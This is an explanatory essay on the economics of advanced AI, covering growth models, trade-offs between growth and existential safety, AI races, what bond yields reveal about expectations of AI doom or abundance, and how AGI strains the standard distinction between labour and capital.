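The yearly chance of extinction may change as an economy grows. New technologies can bring new dangers, but they can also remove old ones, and richer people can afford to spend more on safety. Most of the growth models economists use to study long-run development leave out these effects.

### What a growth model leaves out

A standard growth model explains output, Y, by capital (such as machines and computers), labour and ideas:

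$$Y=AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here K is capital, L is labour, A is the stock of ideas, and α is capital's share of income, about a third. People invest part of what they produce in new capital, but each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so living standards can keep rising only if ideas keep improving. If A grows at 1.33 percent a year, income per person grows faster, at 1.33/(1 − α), or 2 percent, because part of the extra output becomes new capital.

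In this model, a disaster can set the economy back but cannot end it, and new ideas can only make people richer. If a war destroyed half of all capital, output would fall by 21 percent, but at typical rates of growth and depreciation, half of that loss would be recovered within about 13 years.

The simplest way to add AI to a growth model is to treat it as more automation. In a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, production consists of many tasks, and α is the share that machines do. If automation raised α from a third to a half, growth would rise from 2 to 2.7 percent a year. But US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet automated more tasks.

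### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in a 2019 book chapter on AI and growth, explain this steadiness by weak links. When tasks are poor substitutes for each other, output depends mostly on the ones that are hardest to improve. Suppose that people do every task at first, and that when one task becomes 10 percent cheaper than the others, its use rises by only about 5 percent (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1/2). If machines take over a share β of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantities, output can rise at most by a factor of

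$$\frac{1}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

Automation can raise output without limit only if it covers every task. Automating half of all tasks can at most quadruple output, automating 90 percent can raise it at most a hundredfold, and automating 99 percent at most ten thousandfold.

Growth can therefore stay steady while people do fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, long-run growth is θ/(1 − σ). With σ at 1/2, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives 2 percent growth, and 10 percent growth would require automating 5 percent. Workers concentrate in the remaining tasks, and in one of the chapter's examples they still earn about two thirds of all income because those tasks are scarce and essential.

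Research also consists of tasks, so weak links can restrain the growth of ideas too. The restraint disappears if AI does all of the research. In Jones's slides, new ideas then arrive at the rate

$$\dot A=KA^{\phi}$$

where φ is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if they make them harder. More ideas raise output, which pays for more computers, which find more ideas. Suppose capital keeps pace with ideas and growth starts at 10 percent a year. If φ is zero, growth stays at 10 percent. If φ is 0.5, output becomes infinite after 20 years. Physical limits rule that out, but Growiec and Prettner think that full automation could push growth towards 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical pace at which computing hardware has improved.

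Other forecasts are far lower. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, predicts a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over in that time, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14 percent. Growth of 20 to 30 percent a year would multiply output between six and fourteen times over the same period.

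Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of early chatbots and coding assistants, and he left out faster scientific discovery. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, his multiplication would give 25 percent, and explosive growth requires much more. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Tom Davidson's 2026 work finds that automating AI research produces an explosion only under demanding conditions. In his 2026 essay *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones thinks faster growth is distinctly possible but expects weak links to slow it. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive.

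Slow growth wouldn't make AI safe, though. The weak links that hold back output may do much less to hold back harm, because an AI wouldn't need to master tasks such as plumbing to design a lethal virus.

### When safety becomes worth more than growth

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) adds the risk of death to growth theory. He compares innovation to Russian roulette because nearly every new idea makes people richer, but a few could kill a great many of them. He asks whether a society that is already rich should keep taking that risk.

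In the simple version of the model in Jones's 2010 draft, each generation chooses its own growth rate, and faster growth raises the chance of dying. In this example, doubling consumption within a generation would carry a 10 percent chance of death, and slower growth would carry proportionally less. If the curvature of utility, γ, is 2 and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, the first generation chooses to grow by 27 percent, the second by 12 percent and the third by 5 percent. Growth stops when people are 57 percent richer than at the start. With log utility (γ = 1), growth also stops, but only after a 55-fold increase in consumption.

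As in Jones's models of AI, growth stops because the value of life rises faster than consumption. If γ is below 1, growth never stops and people keep accepting the danger, so humanity is certain to go extinct eventually if the danger threatens everyone at once.

The draft also has a fuller model, in which scientists can work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives, such as vaccines and airbags. Growth never stops in that model, but the demand for safety can slow it, for example from 4 percent a year to 1 percent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that growth isn't harmful in this model, just less valuable than safety, and that the two compete for the same scientists.

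### Crossing a dangerous period

In Jones's simple version, a society that stops growing is safe. Philip Trammell, a Stanford economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner dispute that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They argue that once any dangerous technology exists, further progress can lower the total risk, because it can bring solutions sooner and make people willing to pay more for safety.

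Suppose humanity faces a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction until it develops technology that ends the danger. If developing it takes 50 years, the chance of extinction before then is 39 percent. If it takes 25 years at the same yearly risk, the chance is 22 percent. If progress stops halfway and never resumes, extinction is eventually certain. In the previous year's version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine resetting the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and a world that kept resetting would presumably not survive them every time.

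The example assumes that the danger comes from the level of technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Nuclear arsenals carry this kind of risk for as long as they exist. Transition risk comes from the advance itself, such as the first test of a device that nobody fully understands. If doubling the speed of progress also doubles the yearly hazard, the chance of extinction is 39 percent at either speed. Jones's 2024 model of AI and growth implicitly makes this assumption, so in that model the risk depends on where a society stops, not on how quickly it gets there. If doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, the faster crossing carries a 63 percent chance of extinction.

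A mixture of the two risks can produce a safest speed. In this example the state hazard doesn't depend on speed, while the transition hazard rises with its square. The percentages at the top are yearly hazards at today's speed:

| Speed of progress | Time to cross | Extinction risk if state hazard is 1% and transition hazard 0.25% | Extinction risk if state hazard is 0.25% and transition hazard 1% |
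|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 100 years | 65% | 39% |
| Today's | 50 years | 46% | 46% |
| Double | 25 years | 39% | 65% |
| Four times | 12.5 years | 46% | 87% |

The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* reaches the same conclusion in general terms. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate may be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). This is more cautious than the 2024 version, which concluded that concern for survival should typically favour faster progress, though they still think the safest rate "may easily be high". Nobody has measured the two hazards, so nobody knows whether the world is growing faster or slower than that rate.

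### Rich enough to buy safety

Faster growth helps only if the danger eventually ends. If the hazard stayed at 1 percent a year forever, extinction would be certain however fast the economy grew. It would be certain even if the hazard fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, because the cumulative hazard would still grow without limit. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people who say humanity is in a temporary "time of perils" usually give little reason to think the danger will pass.

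Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason. In the 2024 version, the hazard is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where A is now the most that people could consume with their technology and x is the share of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on it or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The exponent α measures how much danger technology adds, and β measures how well sacrifice removes it. If α is 1 and β is 2, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that put all the gains from doubled technology into safety would consume as much as before and face half the hazard. If β were smaller than α, the hazard would rise even then, and no affordable policy could make humanity safe.

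A planner who weighs consumption against survival spends nothing on safety at first, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. The hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, giving up 1 percent of consumption hurts less and the future is worth more, so the planner eventually starts spending on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop.

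In their main illustration, technology grows at 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent, γ is 1.5 and the current hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises for another 25 years and then falls slowly, eventually by about 0.4 percent a year, which halves it roughly every 170 years. A century after the hazard peaks, the planner gives up roughly 70 percent of potential consumption for safety. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent, and suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

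Survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), people want more consumption so persistently that even the planner's best policy lowers the hazard too slowly, and extinction is certain.

The planner's response also makes speed less dangerous when the risk comes from advancing. If γ and β are both 2 and the planner is already buying safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as the yearly hazard rises more slowly than the cube of speed. This is because several experiments happen at once, and one sacrifice protects against all of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this assumption is reasonable for some precautions, such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

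### What an AI race does to the argument

No central planner runs the AI race. Developers decide how much safety to buy, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Suppose the people who choose x in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration count only a third of the loss, as each lab does in Gan's model of a race between three labs. By the same formulas, they start buying safety about 37 years later than the planner would, and the hazard is about 2.4 times as high from then on. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely falls from 65 percent to roughly 40 percent. A third is a high estimate, because labs have no stake in most of what humanity would lose.

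Faster growth still lowers total risk in this example, because decision-makers neglect safety equally at every level of technology and a faster-growing society spends less time at each one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can therefore reply that bad policy makes the world more dangerous without making faster growth harmful. They cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that policy is far from optimal, but conclude that slowing down lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of society becoming richer and more careful sooner.

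A race could be that kind of failure. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, a commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) finds that competitors stop racing once they are rich enough, but often not at the point that is best for all of them. More trust and a larger lead for the front-runner improve the outcome.

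Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case in which faster growth is fatal. Suppose safety improves with time rather than with technology, because institutions need time to learn or diplomats need time to negotiate. In their example, the hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, humanity may survive. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls too slowly and extinction is certain.

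AI safety research may be partly like this. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the danger of having AI systems and the danger of advancing them contribute equally to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the takeoff lasted twice as long and nobody learned anything in the extra time, that chance would rise to 87.5 percent, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would predict. But researchers in the model do learn in that time, which is why slowing down helps.

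The wealth that is supposed to pay for safety may also arrive too late. Ten years of 2 percent growth would make people 22 percent richer, which at γ = 2 raises the value of a year of life from 6 to about 7.5 years of consumption. The much larger increase in wealth would come from the same AI that creates the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that people who expect a richer future have more to protect, so they should buy more safety today. This effect is small if utility has a ceiling. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2, even expecting infinite wealth would raise the value of surviving by less than 8 percent.

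Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that developers should devote relatively more to safety early in a takeoff, when they have the least computing power. Knowledge gained early protects against every later AI model, and in Gan's framework the danger ends with the takeoff. Gan also points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional, so a society can choose how fast it advances but not in which direction. In his main case, a lab moves computing power from customers to safety research without delaying any new capability. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent.

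Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the direction of technological progress matters. Their result assumes that all technology accelerates evenly, and they say that promoting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may work better than changing the overall pace. A race for AGI accelerates one technology, so their argument supports it only if AI speeds up protective technologies at least as much as dangerous ones.

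Racing can also make the transition more dangerous. A lab that fears losing may shorten its tests, which could make the hazard rise faster than speed does. When labs keep their safety findings private, one precaution no longer covers everyone's experiments, and labs have to protect each system separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and that a complete and permanent stop would be safest if all the risk came from advancing.

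2PM goes well beyond Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper when it tells executives that, when danger exists, only speed can reduce their exposure to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they aren't arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also support measures that target a particular danger without slowing broader progress much.

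A temporary pause in frontier AI could meet that standard. Suppose all other technologies together carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, and a safe AI would eliminate that risk. Delaying the AI by a year then adds about 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, plus any risk from AI systems already in use. If the new AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and existing systems add little, the delay makes humanity safer as long as a year of research removes more than a hundredth of the new AI's risk.

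## Do financial markets price the risk?

The models of growth and safety all need an estimate of the danger, and experts' estimates differ enormously. Some economists have looked for a better one in the bond market, where investors with trillions of dollars at stake have to forecast the next 30 years. In a forum post in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone. Rates were low, so the three concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

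### Why riches and death have the same effect

Someone who lends a dollar today gives up the welfare they would get from spending it now, u′(c₀). At a real interest rate r, they get back e^(rt) dollars after t years. They discount the later welfare at the rate of pure time preference, ρ, and they will be alive to enjoy it with probability e^(−δt), where δ is the yearly hazard of extinction. Lending and spending are equally attractive when

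$$u'(c_0)=e^{rt}\,e^{-\rho t}\,e^{-\delta t}\,u'(c_t)$$

If consumption grows at a rate g and the curvature of utility is γ, an extra dollar in year t brings e^(−γgt) times as much welfare as it does today. Putting this into the equation and taking logarithms gives

$$r=\rho+\delta+\gamma g$$

which is the Ramsey rule with the extinction hazard written separately. If the actual rate were lower than this, people would try to borrow and spend more, and their demand for loans would push it up.

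A 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years is a hazard of about 2.2 percent a year, so it adds about 2.2 percentage points to the ten-year real interest rate. Growth can have a much larger effect. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, the real rate is 3 percent if the economy grows by 2 percent a year and 31 percent if it grows by 30 percent.

Those figures assume that everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. When people are unsure, the possibility of very fast growth barely affects long-term interest rates, for the same reason that high rates barely count in Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates. Suppose growth over the next 30 years is equally likely to be 2 or 30 percent. The average is 16 percent, which suggests an interest rate of 17 percent, but the 30-year rate is only 5.3 percent. It would be the same if the alternative to 2 percent growth were extinction, because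 a bond payment is worthless to the dead and almost worthless to people who have become thousands of times richer. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and conclude that bond yields can't be used to distinguish them.

A chance p of doom within 30 years therefore adds −ln(1 − p)/30 to the 30-year rate. A 50 percent chance adds 2.3 percentage points, but a 10 percent chance adds only 0.35 and a 5 percent chance 0.17. The median estimates in the survey of AI researchers were 5 and 10 percent, so bond investors could fully agree with the researchers without anyone noticing a difference in long-term rates.

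Share prices are even harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, so a boom in AI stocks can reflect only the good outcomes. Faster growth could also lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 2, shares whose dividends grow with the economy are worth about 33 times their yearly dividend at 2 percent growth, but only about 3 times at 30 percent.

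### What rates implied

A 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. To estimate what the yield should have been, Chow and colleagues used probabilities based on the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, which imply a roughly 63 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30 percent a year. Their model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI never came. Raising the chance that it would kill everyone from 0 to 100 percent moved the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

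The model's 2.8 percent was already too high, so Chow and colleagues put more weight on the change in the rate than on its level:

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

They judged that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. The last two rows make that case look stronger than it is, because they assume that the yearly chance stays the same after the first five or ten years, which makes transformative AI close to certain within 30. Someone who saw a 50 percent chance of extinction in the first five years and no danger afterwards would expect the 30-year rate to be only 2.3 points higher, but the ten-year rate to be almost 7 points higher. Shorter bonds are therefore better evidence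 against an imminent catastrophe, and the ten-year rate was also 1.6 percent.

A larger problem is that nobody knows what the 30-year rate would have been without AI. If it would have been 1.6 percent, investors were ignoring AI. If it would have been 0.6 percent, they were allowing for a 26 percent chance of doom or something equivalent. The rate had risen by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

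For much of 2025 the 30-year real rate was around 2.5 percent. If AI explained the whole rise of 0.9 points since 2022, it would correspond to an additional 24 percent chance of doom within 30 years. But government deficits can also raise rates, as can companies borrowing to build data centres, regardless of their views on extinction. In a podcast recorded in March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

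### Do rates follow growth and mortality?

The theory depends on real interest rates rising when people expect faster growth, but earlier studies had found only a weak link or none. Those studies usually estimated expected inflation from past inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) instead used inflation-protected bonds and professional forecasts of inflation, along with growth forecasts from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1.

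If rates rise by half a percentage point for each point of growth, a jump from 2 to 30 percent growth would raise them by 14 points, which would still be easy to see. However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in how rates changed, and none of these countries expected growth near 30 percent. The data support the direction of the effect for ordinary changes in growth, but any prediction for 30 percent growth, including the 14-point rise, is an extrapolation.

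Most of the evidence on death comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. After another experiment there corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, they invested more in crops and livestock. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

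Extinction risk could affect saving more than these studies suggest because, as in Growiec and Prettner's model of families, children make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. Nuclear war is closer to extinction in that the danger is shared, and Chow and colleagues' post reports that survey respondents who feared it more saved less. Their 2023 paper reports mostly the opposite, but it appears to have reversed the finding, since one of the studies it cites, by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod, is titled "Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings". Either way, the evidence is a handful of correlations, and most people would expect some survivors after a nuclear war.

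### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested investors' beliefs about AI by measuring how bond yields changed around the release of major models. If a release makes investors expect faster growth or greater danger, yields should rise. Across 15 release events in 2023 and 2024, long-term yields instead fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points between 15 trading days before a release and 15 days after.

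In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi extended the study and renamed it *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026). It now covers 30 release dates at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. To test whether the falls in yields could be chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and measured how yields moved around them. The falls around real releases are statistically significant in the window of 15 days either side, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once (p = 0.039), but not in the window of 30 days either side (p = 0.132).

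To separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them, Andrews and Farboodi also used forecasts from the website Metaculus. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, and yields fell significantly (p = 0.007 after the same correction, in the shorter window). The forecast moved later around the other 13, and yields showed no significant change. Investors seem to respond to good news about AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues' argument predicts.

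In a simple model with γ at 2, the average release would have to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lower the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in that chance would total 2.9 points, so investors would have needed to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9 percent. That alone exceeds the real interest rate at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the implied changes surprisingly large and consider several other explanations.

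AI could make shareholders richer while making other people poorer. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and may expect their wages to lose value, so they save more even though the economy is growing faster. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, proposes instead that AI raises the wealth of households that save a large share of any gain, increasing demand for safe assets.

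AI could also make US government debt safer, since faster growth would raise tax revenue. Andrews and Farboodi find little support for this, because the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around AI model releases.

Changes in the chance of doom or bliss don't fully explain how bond prices moved around AI releases. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors also lowered their expectations of inflation.

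The study covers only 30 release dates, many of them close together, and yields start falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Leaks from early testers could explain the early decline, but so could unrelated news. The results are better evidence that investors pay attention to AI than that they have become less worried about it. They also make low interest rates weaker evidence that advanced AI is far off, because good news about AI may itself lower rates.

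### When AI makes people save more

Chow and colleagues' post said rates would rise under every mainstream model. Their 2023 paper allows some exceptions, and critics have added others. Nicholas Decker points out in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar in 2050 could buy a cure for ageing, people might want to save for 2050 even if they expected to be rich by then. Trammell, who raised a similar objection to Jones's results, has a formal model in which new goods keep the value of extra money high however much people consume.

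This objection applies only to the prospect of abundance. Extinction risk should still raise interest rates, because people can't benefit from new goods if they are dead. If Decker is right, low rates are little evidence about whether AI will bring abundance, but they remain some evidence that investors don't expect extinction.

Uncertainty about growth can also hold rates down. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer from technology companies' spending that expected growth is high but very uncertain. If the long-run growth rate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the rate on a bond that matures in T years is

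$$r=\rho+\gamma\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2s^2T$$

With γ at 2, raising expected growth from 2 to 7 percent adds 10 percentage points to the interest rate. But if the standard deviation around that growth forecast is about 4 points, the uncertainty lowers the yield on a 30-year bond by the same 10 points, because people save more in case growth disappoints and they need the money.

A catastrophe that leaves survivors can also lower interest rates. Some people argue that the sensible response to likely doom is to plan for the cases in which humanity survives. A greater chance of death still makes saving less worthwhile, so this doesn't by itself defeat the interest-rate argument, but it does if the survivors would be poor. At γ = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years would add about a percentage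 point to the ten-year rate, but a 3.3 percent chance of a disaster that halved survivors' consumption would cancel that increase. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs have the same reason to save. An investor who thinks AI is dangerous in several ways may therefore accept a low rate on bonds.

People might also save to gain influence after transformative AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour. Each household's share of the AI workforce depends on how much capital it owns when that happens. In the main case, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI workers. Every household saves to get ahead of the others, but none succeeds because they all do the same. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

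It might seem that so much saving would push interest rates down, but in this model they rise:

| | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's timelines, no competition for AI workers | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra's timelines, with competition | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus timelines, no competition | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus timelines, with competition | 16.34% | 12.47% |

In Maresca's model, lenders demand a high interest rate because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI workers, and anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that share. If bonds also counted, lenders would give up nothing, and the interest rate would fall along with the return on capital as savings accumulated. The result therefore depends on what kind of wealth will bring influence, which nobody knows. Households in the model also save about 80 percent of economic output,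 a prediction Maresca calls extreme.

### Can anyone profit from being right?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has repeatedly asked people who predict an AI catastrophe whether they are short the market, meaning they have bet that prices will fall. If they are confident but haven't made that bet, he doubts they believe what they say. If informed people had placed such bets on a large scale, prices would reflect them. In the Marginal Revolution post *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?*, Cowen also drew attention to Chow and colleagues' argument.

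Both arguments rely on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market consistently. Chow and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger's explosion in 1986, after which investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any official finding. The hypothesis is hard to test because an apparent mistake in prices could always be a mistake in the economist's model of what prices should be. Low interest rates could likewise mean that investors expect nothing unusual or that the model linking AI to interest rates is wrong.

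The natural bet on rising real rates is to sell long-term government bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If real rates rose by 3 points, a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end would lose about 45 percent of its value. Chow and colleagues estimate that investors who foresaw such a rise could have made at least a trillion dollars in the Treasury market alone. They note that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about making this bet.

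Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, but Chow and colleagues reply that the bet pays as soon as other investors become worried, which could happen years earlier. It fails only if catastrophe comes too suddenly for the market to react. That exception is serious because some of the people most worried about AI expect a sudden catastrophe. Even if the bet pays, the winners might have only a few years to spend their money.

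Borrowing avoids the problem because it doesn't require anyone else to change their mind. Someone who borrows 100 dollars for ten years at a real rate of 1.6 percent owes 117 dollars. If they think there is a 20 percent chance that everyone will be dead by then, their expected repayment is only 94 dollars. Chow and colleagues suggest that worried philanthropists borrow now and spend the money on AI safety.

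For ordinary people, though, the benefit is small. Take someone with log utility who earns the same income today and in ten years, and who would neither borrow nor save at 1.6 percent if there were no danger. If they believe in the 20 percent risk, their best plan is to borrow about a tenth of today's income, which makes them better off by the equivalent of about 1 percent of today's consumption. If everyone did this, the interest rate would have to rise by 2.2 points, but each person loses little by not borrowing. Cowen's challenge is therefore fairer to hedge funds than to individual researchers who are worried about the risk.

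Hedge funds have their own reasons to hold back. Commenters on the 2023 post argued that hardly any traders have an estimate for transformative AI, and that a firm such as Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that last for years. Others replied that with so much money at stake, traders have a strong incentive to look for important probabilities they have missed. A trader also doesn't have to hold a 30-year bond for 30 years, since its price changes as soon as opinion does, but this helps only if opinion changes soon. If real rates first fall by one percentage point, someone who has sold a 20-year bond short loses about 22 percent of its price, and their lenders may force them to close the position before they are proved right.

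The commenters also disagreed about how the market handled Covid-19. US share prices began to crash on February 20, 2020. One commenter, whose household had talked on February 6 about stocking up for weeks indoors, saw the delay as a clear failure. Another pointed out that February 21 was the first day that at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading. On either account, the market gave very little warning. If it reacts as late to AI, 30-year bonds may show nothing unusual until shortly before the danger arrives.

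### A good forecast doesn't reduce the danger

Suppose investors all came to believe in a 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years, and the ten-year real interest rate rose from 1.6 to 3.8 percent. Even if their forecast were exactly right, humanity would be no safer. Markets can be efficient, in the sense that prices reflect what people know, and still leave everyone exposed to a risk they would pay to remove.

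The higher interest rate would make it more expensive for AI companies to borrow to build data centres, which might slow the race a little, but it would also make safety research that takes years to pay off harder to finance. Neither effect involves anyone paying for survival, because there is no market for it. An investor with a $10 billion portfolio gains about $100 million from a measure that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even if the measure is worth trillions to everyone else. A bond trader who discovers that a lab's new model is dangerous can make money by selling bonds without warning anyone.

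Calm markets could also mislead governments. Investors may expect little danger because they assume governments will step in if AI becomes too risky. If governments then treat low interest rates as a reason not to step in, the investors' forecast will be wrong.

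## Which assumptions of economics fail if AI can replace people entirely?

Nearly all the models so far assume that people own the machines and are the consumers, that contracts signed today will be honored tomorrow, and that AI, however powerful, is something people use. Even in the bond-market models with 30 percent growth, human savers collect the interest. Economists rarely state these assumptions, which work well for tractors and spreadsheets but may not hold for an AI that can do everything a person can.

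In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* that economics courses leave people worse at thinking about AGI than science fiction films do. By AGI he meant a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that could found and run companies, do research and learn new skills on its own. He stressed that nobody had built one yet. His complaints concern labour and capital, equilibrium, GDP and trade, and economists have good answers to some of them.

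### Labour, capital or neither

In a standard growth model, capital is what people make and own, and labour is the work people do. The model's wage predictions depend on whether AI is classified as capital or labour. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the capital stock raises wages by 26 percent, because each worker has more to work with. If the model counts AI as labour, adding ten AI workers for every human one lowers wages by 55 percent when other capital stays the same. Wages recover only when that capital has grown elevenfold, as the workforce has.

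AGI would have features of both labour and capital. A company could manufacture, own and copy it, but AGI could also learn a new job, make plans and start a business. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay on economists' hidden assumptions, notes that slavery already blurred the distinction, since slaves did the work of labourers while their owners held them as property.

Jakub Growiec, the economist who co-wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, agreed with Byrnes and had already proposed a different division. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, start from the idea that all production needs physical action and instructions for it:

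$$Y=F(X,S)$$

Hardware (X) covers muscles, machines and computer chips, while software (S) covers human thinking and computer programs. Inputs of the same kind can replace each other, as when a crane replaces arms or a program replaces a clerk. But hardware can't replace software, because a crane can't lift anything without instructions.

Before computers, all instructions came from human brains. If machines also did all the physical work, hardware would be capital and software would be labour, so the usual model is a special case of the hardware-software model. The hardware-software division separates mechanisation, in which machines replace muscles, from automation, in which programs replace thinking. Economists often point out that the Industrial Revolution created new jobs as it destroyed old ones. Growiec and his co-authors call this false comfort, because many of the new jobs used people's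 minds and that history doesn't show what happens when machines take over the thinking as well.

In a simple version of the formula, output is Y = 2/(1/X + 1/S), where X is hardware, S is software, and both start at 1. If only people can supply the software, unlimited hardware can at most double output. If AI can supply it, and companies can copy the AI onto every new chip, software grows along with hardware and output can grow without limit.

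Growiec and colleagues also measured hardware and software in the United States from 1968 to 2019. Machines' share of hardware rose, as did programs' share of software, and software as a whole grew faster than hardware. But these data don't test the framework's most dramatic predictions, that growth will speed up about tenfold and labour's share of income will fall towards zero. Growiec explains in his summary, *The Hardware-Software Framework*, that human thinking and digital software have so far been complements overall, because some tasks still needed people. The predictions assume that the two become substitutes once AI can do every essential task.

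The framework handles copying well but is less suited to AI that has its own aims. It still treats software as an input that somebody uses, whereas an AI that founded a company would itself be an employer.

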